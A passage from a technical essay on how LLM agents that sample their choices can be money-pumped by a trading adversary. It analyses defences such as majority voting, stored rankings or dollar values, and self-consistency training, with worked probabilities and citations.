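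This rule also makes the square-root result easier to see. It raises the odds of a single draw to the power k. If one draw accepts a trade with odds of e^(−g/t) to 1, the rule accepts it with odds of e^(−kg/t) to 1, the same formula with t/k in place of t. The most the exploiter can earn per offer therefore falls from 0.28t to 0.28t/k. An evenly split pair takes k² draws on average to produce a lead of k, so the loss again falls with the square root of the number of draws. With t = $10 and k = 5, the exploiter can earn at most $0.56 per offer, and at that price a decision takes about 22 draws. With a fixed vote of 21 draws, the exploiter can earn up to $0.74.

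For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares the odds, exactly as waiting for a two-vote lead does, but without extra calls. At temperature zero, a single call gives the majority answer. Voting is worth the extra calls when the model reasons before answering.

### Temperature zero is not a vote

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, as software does at temperature zero. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about A and B in three ways, and each opening determines the rest of the reasoning.

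| Opening | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Price first | 0.4 | A |
| Reliability first | 0.3 | B |
| Support first | 0.3 | B |

Greedy decoding always starts with price and answers A. A vote over sampled answers selects B, which comes up in 60% of the samples.

Greedy answers never vary in this example, so an exploiter can't profit from trading A and B back and forth. But transitive majorities don't guarantee transitive greedy answers. Suppose every line of reasoning prefers A to B and B to C. Between A and C, the most likely line, with probability 0.4, leads to C, and two others, with probability 0.3 each, lead to A. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the greedy answers form a cycle because they favor C over A. A system at temperature zero therefore pays a fee on every offer. Sampling once would cost less, at 3 / (1/0.4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.67 fees per offer, and a large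 enough vote would cost almost nothing.

The vote and the greedy answer do disagree in practice. The gain from voting that Wang and colleagues measured for PaLM-540B means that the two differed on at least 17.9% of the problems. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) found that, for small models on mathematics, the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. Neither study compares options that a system might trade, so nobody knows how often greedy preferences form cycles when majority preferences don't.

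A temperature of zero may not produce the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, describes 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

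The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The load on the server therefore slightly changes the scores behind each user's answer. When He replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster of two such versions increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

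Such small changes can reverse a one-token answer only if the top two scores are almost equal, and an exploiter who sets prices will look for those cases. A model that reasons first has many more points at which a near-tie can change what it writes next. In a small test on 20 questions, Mehta ran each model five times at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions every time, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences of actions per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Different actions can lead to the same final answer, so the answers may have varied less.

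### Ties, and keeping what one holds

A vote with an even number of draws can tie, and the tie-breaking rule affects the fees. Here are three rules for a vote of four with P(A over B) = 0.7.

| If the vote is two against two | Accepts B when holding A | Accepts A when holding B | Fee rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Take the first alphabetically | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
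| Keep the current item | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Bahuguna broke ties alphabetically, which is harmless when the aim is to measure accuracy. For a system that trades, this rule makes the result depend on the items' names. If A and B swapped names, the fee rate would be 0.45, worse than with a single draw. Keeping the current item when there is a tie works whatever the names are. With four draws, it does about as well as an ordinary vote of 11, and the system only has to track which item it holds.

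The voting rule matters most for a pair that splits 50–50. A simple majority vote on such a pair is a coin flip however many draws it takes, so the fee rate stays at 0.5. The operator can instead require a clear lead before the system swaps, such as at least 15 of 21 votes. An evenly split pair then produces a swap only 4% of the time, and the fee rate falls to 0.04. A swap favoured in 70% of draws still goes through on 55% of offers.

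Mehta tested the strictest version of this on questions: agents answered only when all three runs agreed. Three of the four models then answered 54% to 62% of the questions, and their accuracy on those rose to between 87% and 88%. Applied to trades, the rule would accept a swap only if all three draws favour it. With P(A over B) = 0.7, a system holding A then accepts B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and one holding B accepts A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The fee rate is 2 / (1/0.027 + 1/0.343) ≈ 0.05, the same as for a vote of 21.

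Requiring every draw to accept makes the system miss good trades. Suppose t = $10 and someone offers an item worth $10 more to the system, even after the fee. A single draw accepts 73% of the time and a majority vote of 21 draws about 99% of the time, but three draws all accept only 39% of the time. An operator who expects mostly honest offers should probably prefer the vote. An operator who expects exploiters, or whose options are all about equally good, loses little by making the system reluctant to trade.

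### Votes over a menu

So far each vote has been between two items. With three or more on the menu, the most common answer can be the one that the pairwise majorities rank last. Suppose a model's answers come from these rankings:

- ABC with probability 40%
- BCA with probability 35%
- CBA with probability 25%

When the model chooses among A, B and C, it picks A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, so A wins the vote. But in pairwise comparisons, B beats A 60 to 40, C beats A 60 to 40, and B beats C 75 to 25. The majority ranking is therefore B, C, A, which has no cycle and puts A last.

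An exploiter can use the mismatch against a system that votes. When the system holds B, the exploiter offers a choice between keeping B, swapping it for A and swapping it for C, and the vote goes to A. The exploiter then offers only to swap A back for B, and the vote goes to B. Although the system's majority preferences are transitive, it pays a fee on almost every offer if each vote uses enough draws, and adding draws makes the loss more certain.

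One remedy is to hold only pairwise votes. The system holds a vote between two items, then between the winner and the next item, until it has gone through them all. If the majorities are transitive and every vote matches the true majority preference, the top item wins whatever the order, because nothing beats it. This takes k − 1 votes for k items. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tests a similar procedure for choosing among an agent's own attempts at a task, but uses a single comparison instead of a vote at each step.

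Another option is to give up the current item only for one that wins more than half of the votes. In the example, A gets 40%, so the system keeps B. If the answers come from a mixture of rankings, this rule is safe with enough draws. An item that more than half of the rankings put first also beats each other item in a pairwise vote, so every swap moves the system up its majority ranking and the system can pay at most k − 1 fees. Unlike pairwise voting, though, this rule relies on the mixture assumption. The moral comparisons that Wasson and colleagues collected mostly didn't fit a mixture, and a model's judgments may change when it is given three options instead of two.

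### Free-form actions and long tasks

Voting works only when some answers match. Wang and colleagues limit self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, and suggest extending it to open text if there were a good way to tell whether two texts agree. If an agent drafts ten emails to a supplier, all ten will differ, so each will get one vote.

Some systems have a model read all the attempts and produce the final result. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for long research tasks, where the useful evidence is scattered through the attempts, and reports better results than other ways of combining them. This gives incomplete protection against a money pump, because the final result is still a single sample from the model that reads the attempts. It may vary less than a single attempt because it draws on several, but it isn't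 the choice of a majority. A purchasing agent can often avoid this problem by voting only on whether to accept an offer, and then writing the email once.

Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They used 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they sampled answers until one led by three votes, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted. The system finished without an error. By their calculation, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps covered by each vote, because two answers count as the same only if every step matches. If each step is right 90% of the time, ten steps in a row are right about 35% of the time.

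The same arithmetic supports voting at each trade. If a system follows its ranking with probability 0.9 on each draw and keeps drawing until one option leads by three votes, each decision departs from the ranking with probability 1/(1 + 9³) ≈ 0.0014. The system then gets through seven decisions without a departure 99% of the time, up from 48% with single draws. This takes fewer than four draws per decision on average. The system must vote on proposed actions before carrying any out, because it can't repeat an action such as signing a contract and keep only the most common result.

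All these figures assume that the draws in a vote are independent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models votes in which a shared shock can make every sample fail together, and extra samples don't reduce that part of the error. An agent's draws might share a search result that changes from one decision to the next. Suppose the shared result settles every draw the same way in one decision out of ten, and favours B in 30% of those cases. The vote then goes wrong at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, whatever its size, and the fee rate can't fall below about 0.06. Repeating the search for each draw would remove this source of error, but it would make every vote slower and more expensive.

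## Keeping one ranking across decisions

A voting system makes each decision afresh. It draws new samples each time the same two contracts come up, and if its majority preferences form a cycle, it follows the cycle. An operator can instead make later choices agree with earlier ones, either by storing information between decisions or by changing the model itself. Any strict ranking protects against a money pump, because a system that always follows one such ranking of k items pays at most k − 1 fees, even if most samples disagree with that ranking. Some of these designs provide this protection without ensuring that the system ends up with the item the model usually prefers.

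### Remembering earlier choices

Within a conversation, the software normally sends the model everything said so far, so the prompt for a new choice includes the earlier choices. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that models questioned in separate sessions must have intransitive preferences, but that a capable enough model could stay coherent over a single conversation. The first claim is too strong. He thinks that once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings, a cycle is guaranteed, even if the model always gives its most likely answer. But a Bradley–Terry model gives every ranking some probability, and its majority preferences never form a cycle.

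The second claim is only about what is possible, since a model can still contradict the earlier choices in its prompt. Software can enforce consistency by checking before each draw whether earlier choices already settle the comparison. If the system has picked A over B and B over C, the software picks A over C without sampling the model. All the choices in the conversation then fit one ranking, and every paid swap moves the system up that ranking, so it pays at most k − 1 fees.

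The ranking a system settles on depends on the order of the questions. In Example 2, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. A system that faces A against B and then B against C reaches the majority ranking ABC with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it faces A against C first, then B against C, and then A against B if their order is still open, that probability falls to 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45. With probability 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41, it picks C over A and then B over C, which commits it to B over A, a choice it would make only 10% of the time if asked directly.

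The record disappears when a new session begins. With two items and P(A over B) = 0.7, a system that sticks to its first choice in each session pays at most one fee per session. It pays that fee when its choice differs from the one it made in the previous session, which happens 42% of the time. An exploiter who can open a new session for every offer therefore collects an average of 0.42 fees per offer, the same as if the system had no memory.

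Saving the answers to a file solves this, but the system must apply the same check for implied answers to the file. If it only saves the first answer to each pair, it can save a cycle. In Example 2 this happens with probability 0.37, the chance that three independent draws form a cycle, and the system then pays on every later offer.

### One random number for every choice

Fixing the seed makes the same prompt produce the same answer every time, but it doesn't make the answers to different prompts consistent with each other. Suppose the seed determines a single number U between 0 and 1, and the software picks the first-named option whenever U is below that option's choice probability. In Example 2 this gives three cases.

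| U | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | A | B | A | Ranking ABC |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | A | B | C | Cycle |
| Above 0.9 | B | C | C | Ranking CBA |

For 35% of seeds, the system picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, and pays on every offer. For the other seeds it has a ranking and eventually stops paying, so the long-run fee rate averaged over seeds is 0.35, compared with 0.675 for fresh samples. An operator who runs every copy of the system on one randomly chosen seed has a 35% chance that every copy pays on every offer.

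A better way of turning seeds into answers could reduce the share of seeds that produce a cycle from 35%, but not below 25%. If the choice probabilities stay the same, the score used to prove the triangle inequality must average 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25 across seeds. A ranking scores at most 1 and the cycle scores 2, so at least a quarter of the seeds must produce the cycle. When the probabilities fit a mixture of rankings, some scheme avoids cycles altogether, but using a single U for every choice may still produce them. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, for example, values of U between 0.55 and 0.60 give a cycle.

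A fixed seed can also make the listing order matter. Let P(A over B) be 0.7 in both orders. If U is 0.2, the system answers A to "A or B?" and B to "B or A?", because 0.2 is below both 0.7 and 0.3. It always picks the first-named item when U is below 0.3, and always picks the second when U is above 0.7. So for 60% of seeds, an exploiter who controls the order collects a fee on every offer, even though the model has no order bias. Software that assigns U by the item's name instead of its place in the question would prevent this, but not the cycles.

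When a model reasons before it answers, the same seed is soon applied to different text for different prompts, so its answers on different pairs are probably close to independent draws. Each answer is drawn once and then repeated, as with the file that stores only first answers.

### Drawing one ranking and keeping it

An operator can avoid stored cycles by having the software build a single list, which will be a ranking whatever the model answers. The software places the first item and asks the model whether the second goes above or below it. It then inserts each further item by having the model compare it with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of the remaining half, and so on. Ten items form 45 pairs, but this method takes at most 25 comparisons.

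Keeping one ranking works even when the majority preferences are cyclic. In Example 1 (the Condorcet mixture), a system that draws one of the three rankings and keeps it pays at most two fees in its lifetime, whereas a voting system pays on nearly every offer.

The drawback is that the kept ranking may differ from the majority ranking. With the two mixtures that both give probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the system draws the majority ranking ABC 55% of the time from one mixture and 45% from the other. When the answers come equally from BACD, ACBD and ABDC, the kept ranking never matches the majority ranking ABCD.

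If A is worth $8.47 more than B and one draw picks A 70% of the time, an operator who stores the result of one draw has a 30% chance of keeping the wrong order and forgoing $8.47 for good. But a system that draws a new sample for each offer also holds B 30% of the time, and it pays fees as well. Storing one draw therefore gives items of the same average quality with almost no fees. Outcomes vary more, however, because one unlucky draw decides every later choice in every session that consults the list. Taking a majority vote of 21 draws before storing the answer cuts the chance of the wrong order from 30% to about 3%, and the operator has to run the vote only once.

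### Looking up stored values

To follow the majority ranking, the operator can hold a large vote on every pair in advance, check that the results contain no cycle, and store them. Ten items make 45 pairs, so 21 draws per pair take 945 draws, or $9.45 at one cent each. Holding a vote of 21 for each decision would cost the same over 45 decisions. Sorting the items by votes takes at most 25 comparisons, or 525 draws, but it would miss a cycle among pairs it never compared.

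A bare ranking can put A above B, but it doesn't show whether A is worth a $5 fee. The system can decide this if it stores a dollar value for each item and accepts a swap only when the offered item's value exceeds the held item's value by more than the fee. Every accepted trade then raises the sum of the held item's value and the system's cash. Returning to the same item with less cash would lower that sum, so no sequence of accepted trades can do it, at any prices and with any number of items. The system would always refuse the exploiter who gave B and $7.22 for A when A was worth $20 more than B.

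Values fitted to samples always give a transitive order, but it may differ from the majority order. Suppose P(A over B) = P(A over C) = 0.55 and P(B over C) = 0.95. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the majority ranking is ABC. Each item's chances of winning add up to 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of draws on each pair orders the items by these totals, so it puts B first. The system would then give up A for B, against the majority, but only once. The scores that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' answers could also differ from the majority on close pairs.

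The stored numbers also have sampling error. With 200 draws at P(A over B) = 0.7, the standard error of the log odds is 1/√(200 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.154. If the scale of the noise is $10, the estimated difference between A and B is $8.47, with a standard error of about $1.54. At one cent a draw, the 200 draws cost $2, about as much as ten votes of 21 draws each.

New items are the weak point, because somebody has to value them, and an exploiter can keep inventing them. Suppose it offers 1,000 variants of one contract, all equally good, each for a tiny fee, and the system's valuations contain independent errors. The system swaps only when a variant's estimate is higher than that of the one it holds, which is always the highest so far. The nth variant beats the original and all earlier variants with probability 1/(n + 1), so the expected number of fees is

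1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,001 ≈ 6.5.

A system that flipped a coin for each offer would pay about 500. Storing the values slows this attack, because each success raises the value that the next offer must beat.

Looking up a stored value also keeps an offer's wording from affecting the choice itself. But wording matters again if a model has to decide which entry an offer matches, since a seller could describe a familiar contract so that it looks new. The values also need updating when the contracts change, and the system might pay to switch each time.

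### Refusing to pay for the way back

An operator who has no ranking can block the last step of the money pump by forbidding the system to pay for an item it has already given up. This is a narrower form of the rule for agents with preferential gaps, which forbids choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. With k items, the system can acquire each of the k − 1 items it didn't start with only once, so it pays at most k − 1 fees.

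The system follows no ranking, so it can end up with the wrong item. If it holds A and accepts B 30% of the time, the probability that it gives up A within ten offers is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The rule then stops it from correcting the mistake. Under the earlier logistic noise, with a scale of $10, an exploiter needs about 149 offers on average to get an item worth $50 more than the one it gives in return, and the rule makes the system's loss permanent.

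If the system has no preference between A and B, having to keep B costs it only the first fee. If it really prefers A and its choices vary because of error, the fees that the rule saves may be worth less than having A.

The rule also needs a record that lasts beyond the session and still identifies A if its product code changes. If a company runs many sessions, they all need to share this record. Otherwise one session can pay to swap A for B while another pays to swap B for A, even though neither takes back anything it gave up.

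### Training a model on its own majority answers

All of these designs leave the model unchanged. Training can instead change the model's choice probabilities so that a single sample gives the majority answer, without memory or extra calls.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model toward its own most common answers with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. For each question without a known answer, the method samples 64 responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest. The aim is accuracy, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

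Suppose a model trained with such a reward chooses between A and B, and let v be the chance that A wins the vote. *PowerFlow* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this training in which each round multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((2v − 1)/β), where β limits how far one round can move the model. With β = 1, five samples per vote and a starting probability of 0.70 for A, A wins the vote 84% of the time, so its odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × e^0.67 ≈ 4.58 after one round.

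| Round | P(A over B) | Fee rate between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The factor that multiplies the odds grows from about 1.96 in the first round to 2.49 and then 2.69, because the favored option wins more of the votes as the split becomes more lopsided. A pair that starts at 0.55 reaches only 0.60 in the first round. *PowerFlow* proves that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 in the limit if it starts ahead of every other answer. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the matching result for questions with two answers, where a probability above one half rises and one below it falls.

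Neither theorem relates one question to another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the training strengthens all three majorities. Goldstein gives an example in which a model's answers come from the ranking ABC 40% of the time and from BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each. Each majority in the cycle is then 60%, so an exploiter collects an average of 0.6 fees per offer when the model acts on single samples. Training that pushes all three probabilities close to 1 removes the randomness that slowed the money pump, and the exploiter then collects a fee on nearly every offer.

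Real training is also noisier than the idealised version, and the noise matters most for close pairs. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study how a question locks into one answer. Their illustration has two close leaders among ten options and uses groups of eight samples. The runner-up wins in 30% of runs, because a few lucky early groups put it ahead and the reward then widens its lead. They count a question as decided when one answer reaches 95%. In the question sets that they kept training on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

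This could turn transitive majorities into a permanent cycle. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, suppose the first two pairs settle on their majority answers and the minority answer wins the close pair 30% of the time, as in the illustration. In that 30% of cases, the trained model picks A over B, B over C and C over A on nearly every draw. Instead of a fee rate of 0.56, the operator would have a 30% chance of a rate close to 1 and a 70% chance of a rate close to zero.

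*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error from having few samples shrinks exponentially as the group of samples grows, as it does for votes at each decision. Shared parameters are a harder problem. Hwang and colleagues show that training on the trailing answers also shifts the gap between the two leaders, so the answer that starts ahead may lose even without unlucky samples.

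*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a gentler method. It trains the model to prefer a response with the most common answer to one with the least common, and weights each example by the difference in votes divided by the number of samples. With two options and eight samples, a 7 to 1 split gets a weight of 0.75, a 5 to 3 split gets 0.25, and a tie gets zero. Close pairs therefore have little influence on training, which should make it less likely that the model learns the wrong preference by chance. But the model's choices on those pairs stay noisy, and those are the pairs an exploiter looks for. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) makes the same tradeoff more strictly, by rewarding a majority answer only when it has enough support and a clear lead over the second.

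Prasad and colleagues found that this kind of training made their models more consistent with each round, to the point that the researchers had to sample at a higher temperature to find responses to reject. But it doesn't make a single answer equivalent to a vote. Before training, Llama-3 8B scored 41.2% on school mathematics problems with single greedy answers and 51.8% with a vote of eight answers. After two rounds it scored 63.9% and 71.1%, so the greedy answer and the vote still differed on at least 7% of the problems.

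### When training strengthens a habit

Training could strengthen the effect of listing order instead of removing it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a bias towards one output, receives the majority-vote signal from every problem at once, whereas a parameter specific to one problem receives only that problem's share. A habit of picking the first option is such a bias. If it decides the majority on many close pairs, the reward strengthens it on all of them together, and an exploiter who controls the order can then collect a fee on almost every offer.

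*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on its own majority answers to mathematics problems, ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. The training reward kept rising while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. After the same collapse, a purchasing system that replies "1" or "2" to choose between listed contracts would almost always take the first.

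In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tried that bases the reward on a model's own answers or confidence. They conclude that such methods sharpen what a model already prefers. Accuracy did not collapse when they trained on small, specialised sets of questions. This is mildly encouraging for an operator with ten contracts, because comparing every pair in both listing orders takes only 90 questions. However, nobody seems to have tried this with choices between items to trade.

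One method that He and colleagues list also takes a majority vote on a rephrased version of each question and rewards answers that match that vote. The operator could adapt this by pooling votes from both listing orders before deciding which answer to reward. A model that always picked the first option would then produce a tie, so the habit would earn nothing on average.

To prevent cycles, the operator could fit a single ranking to the pooled votes and reward agreement with that ranking instead of with each pair's majority. The two rewards coincide when the majorities are transitive and the ranking fits them well, but when the majorities form a cycle, only the ranking gives the model a consistent target. Zuo and colleagues' results suggest, however, that the majority can change during training. In one of their experiments, the trained model's average single answer was over 20 points more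 accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the trained model can't simply have copied that vote. An operator who wants to keep the original ranking should store it before training begins.

### Penalties for incoherent choices

Andrews proposes to train for consistency directly, with a penalty that is zero when some well-defined objective could explain all of a model's choices. He uses his measure of sure loss for probabilities and the critical cost efficiency index for purchases. The index measures how far a shopper's budgets must shrink before the contradictions in their purchases disappear.

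The shopper from earlier spends $5 on each of two baskets when the other would have cost $4. If one counts only 80% of each budget, or $4, the shopper can just afford the other basket. If one counts any less, the other basket is out of reach, so neither purchase reveals a preference and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The money pump index is also 20% here, but Andrews is wary of using it in training because it can jump when purchases change only slightly. A third penalty applies the same idea of relaxing the test to bets on uncertain events, and is zero when one set of beliefs and one utility function explain all the bets.

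The penalties would favour following some ranking, but not the majority one in particular. Andrews says coherence isn't enough, since a model that passes every test could still have terrible aims. The penalties therefore complement majority answers, which give the training a direction but allow cycles. Andrews also wants to penalise a model for changing its choice when the same problem is worded differently. That penalty is the most relevant to an exploiter who writes the offers.

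Whether a penalty for contradictory choices would reduce random variation depends on how the trainer calculates it. If each choice in a batch is a single draw, variation between draws produces contradictions, so the penalty discourages it. If the trainer averages many draws before checking for contradictions, a model can avoid the penalty entirely and remain as erratic as before. Even with single draws, a zero penalty shows only that the choices in that batch were consistent.

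Current scores leave little room for improvement on simple tests. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index in four kinds of budgeting task, though the tasks involved only two goods and few budgets. He suggests harder tests, perhaps using a second model to search for problems that expose contradictions. He does not report training a model with the penalties, so their effect on single-sample choices is unknown.

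### The designs compared

In the table, k is the number of items, and the losses assume tiny fees and an exploiter with unlimited offers.

| Design | Ranking followed | Memory needed | Cost | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | None reliably | None | One call per decision | With three items and transitive majorities, up to nearly 3/4 of a fee per offer |
| Vote at each decision | Majority, including any cycle | None | Many calls per decision | Fees on close pairs; nearly one fee per offer in a cycle |
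| Choices remembered in a conversation, with implied answers enforced | Some ranking, set by early draws | The conversation | Little | Up to k − 1 fees per conversation |
| Fixed seed | Some ranking or a cycle | The seed | None | In Example 2, one fee per offer for at least 25% of seeds |
| One ranking drawn and kept | Some ranking, perhaps a minority one | The ranking | A few calls, once | Up to k − 1 fees in total; possibly a worse item |
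| Stored majority ranking | Majority, if it has no cycle | The ranking | Hundreds of calls, once | Up to k − 1 fees in total; new items and prices |
| Stored dollar values | Some ranking, usually close to the majority | The values | Hundreds of calls, once | No money pump on valued items; errors in valuing new ones |
| No paying to return | None | Every item given up | Little | Up to k − 1 fees in total; possibly stuck with the worst item |
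| Training on majority answers | Usually the majority, including any cycle | None | A training run | Few fees if the result is a ranking; nearly one per offer if it is a cycle |
| Coherence penalties | Some ranking, if training succeeds | None | A training run | Unknown |
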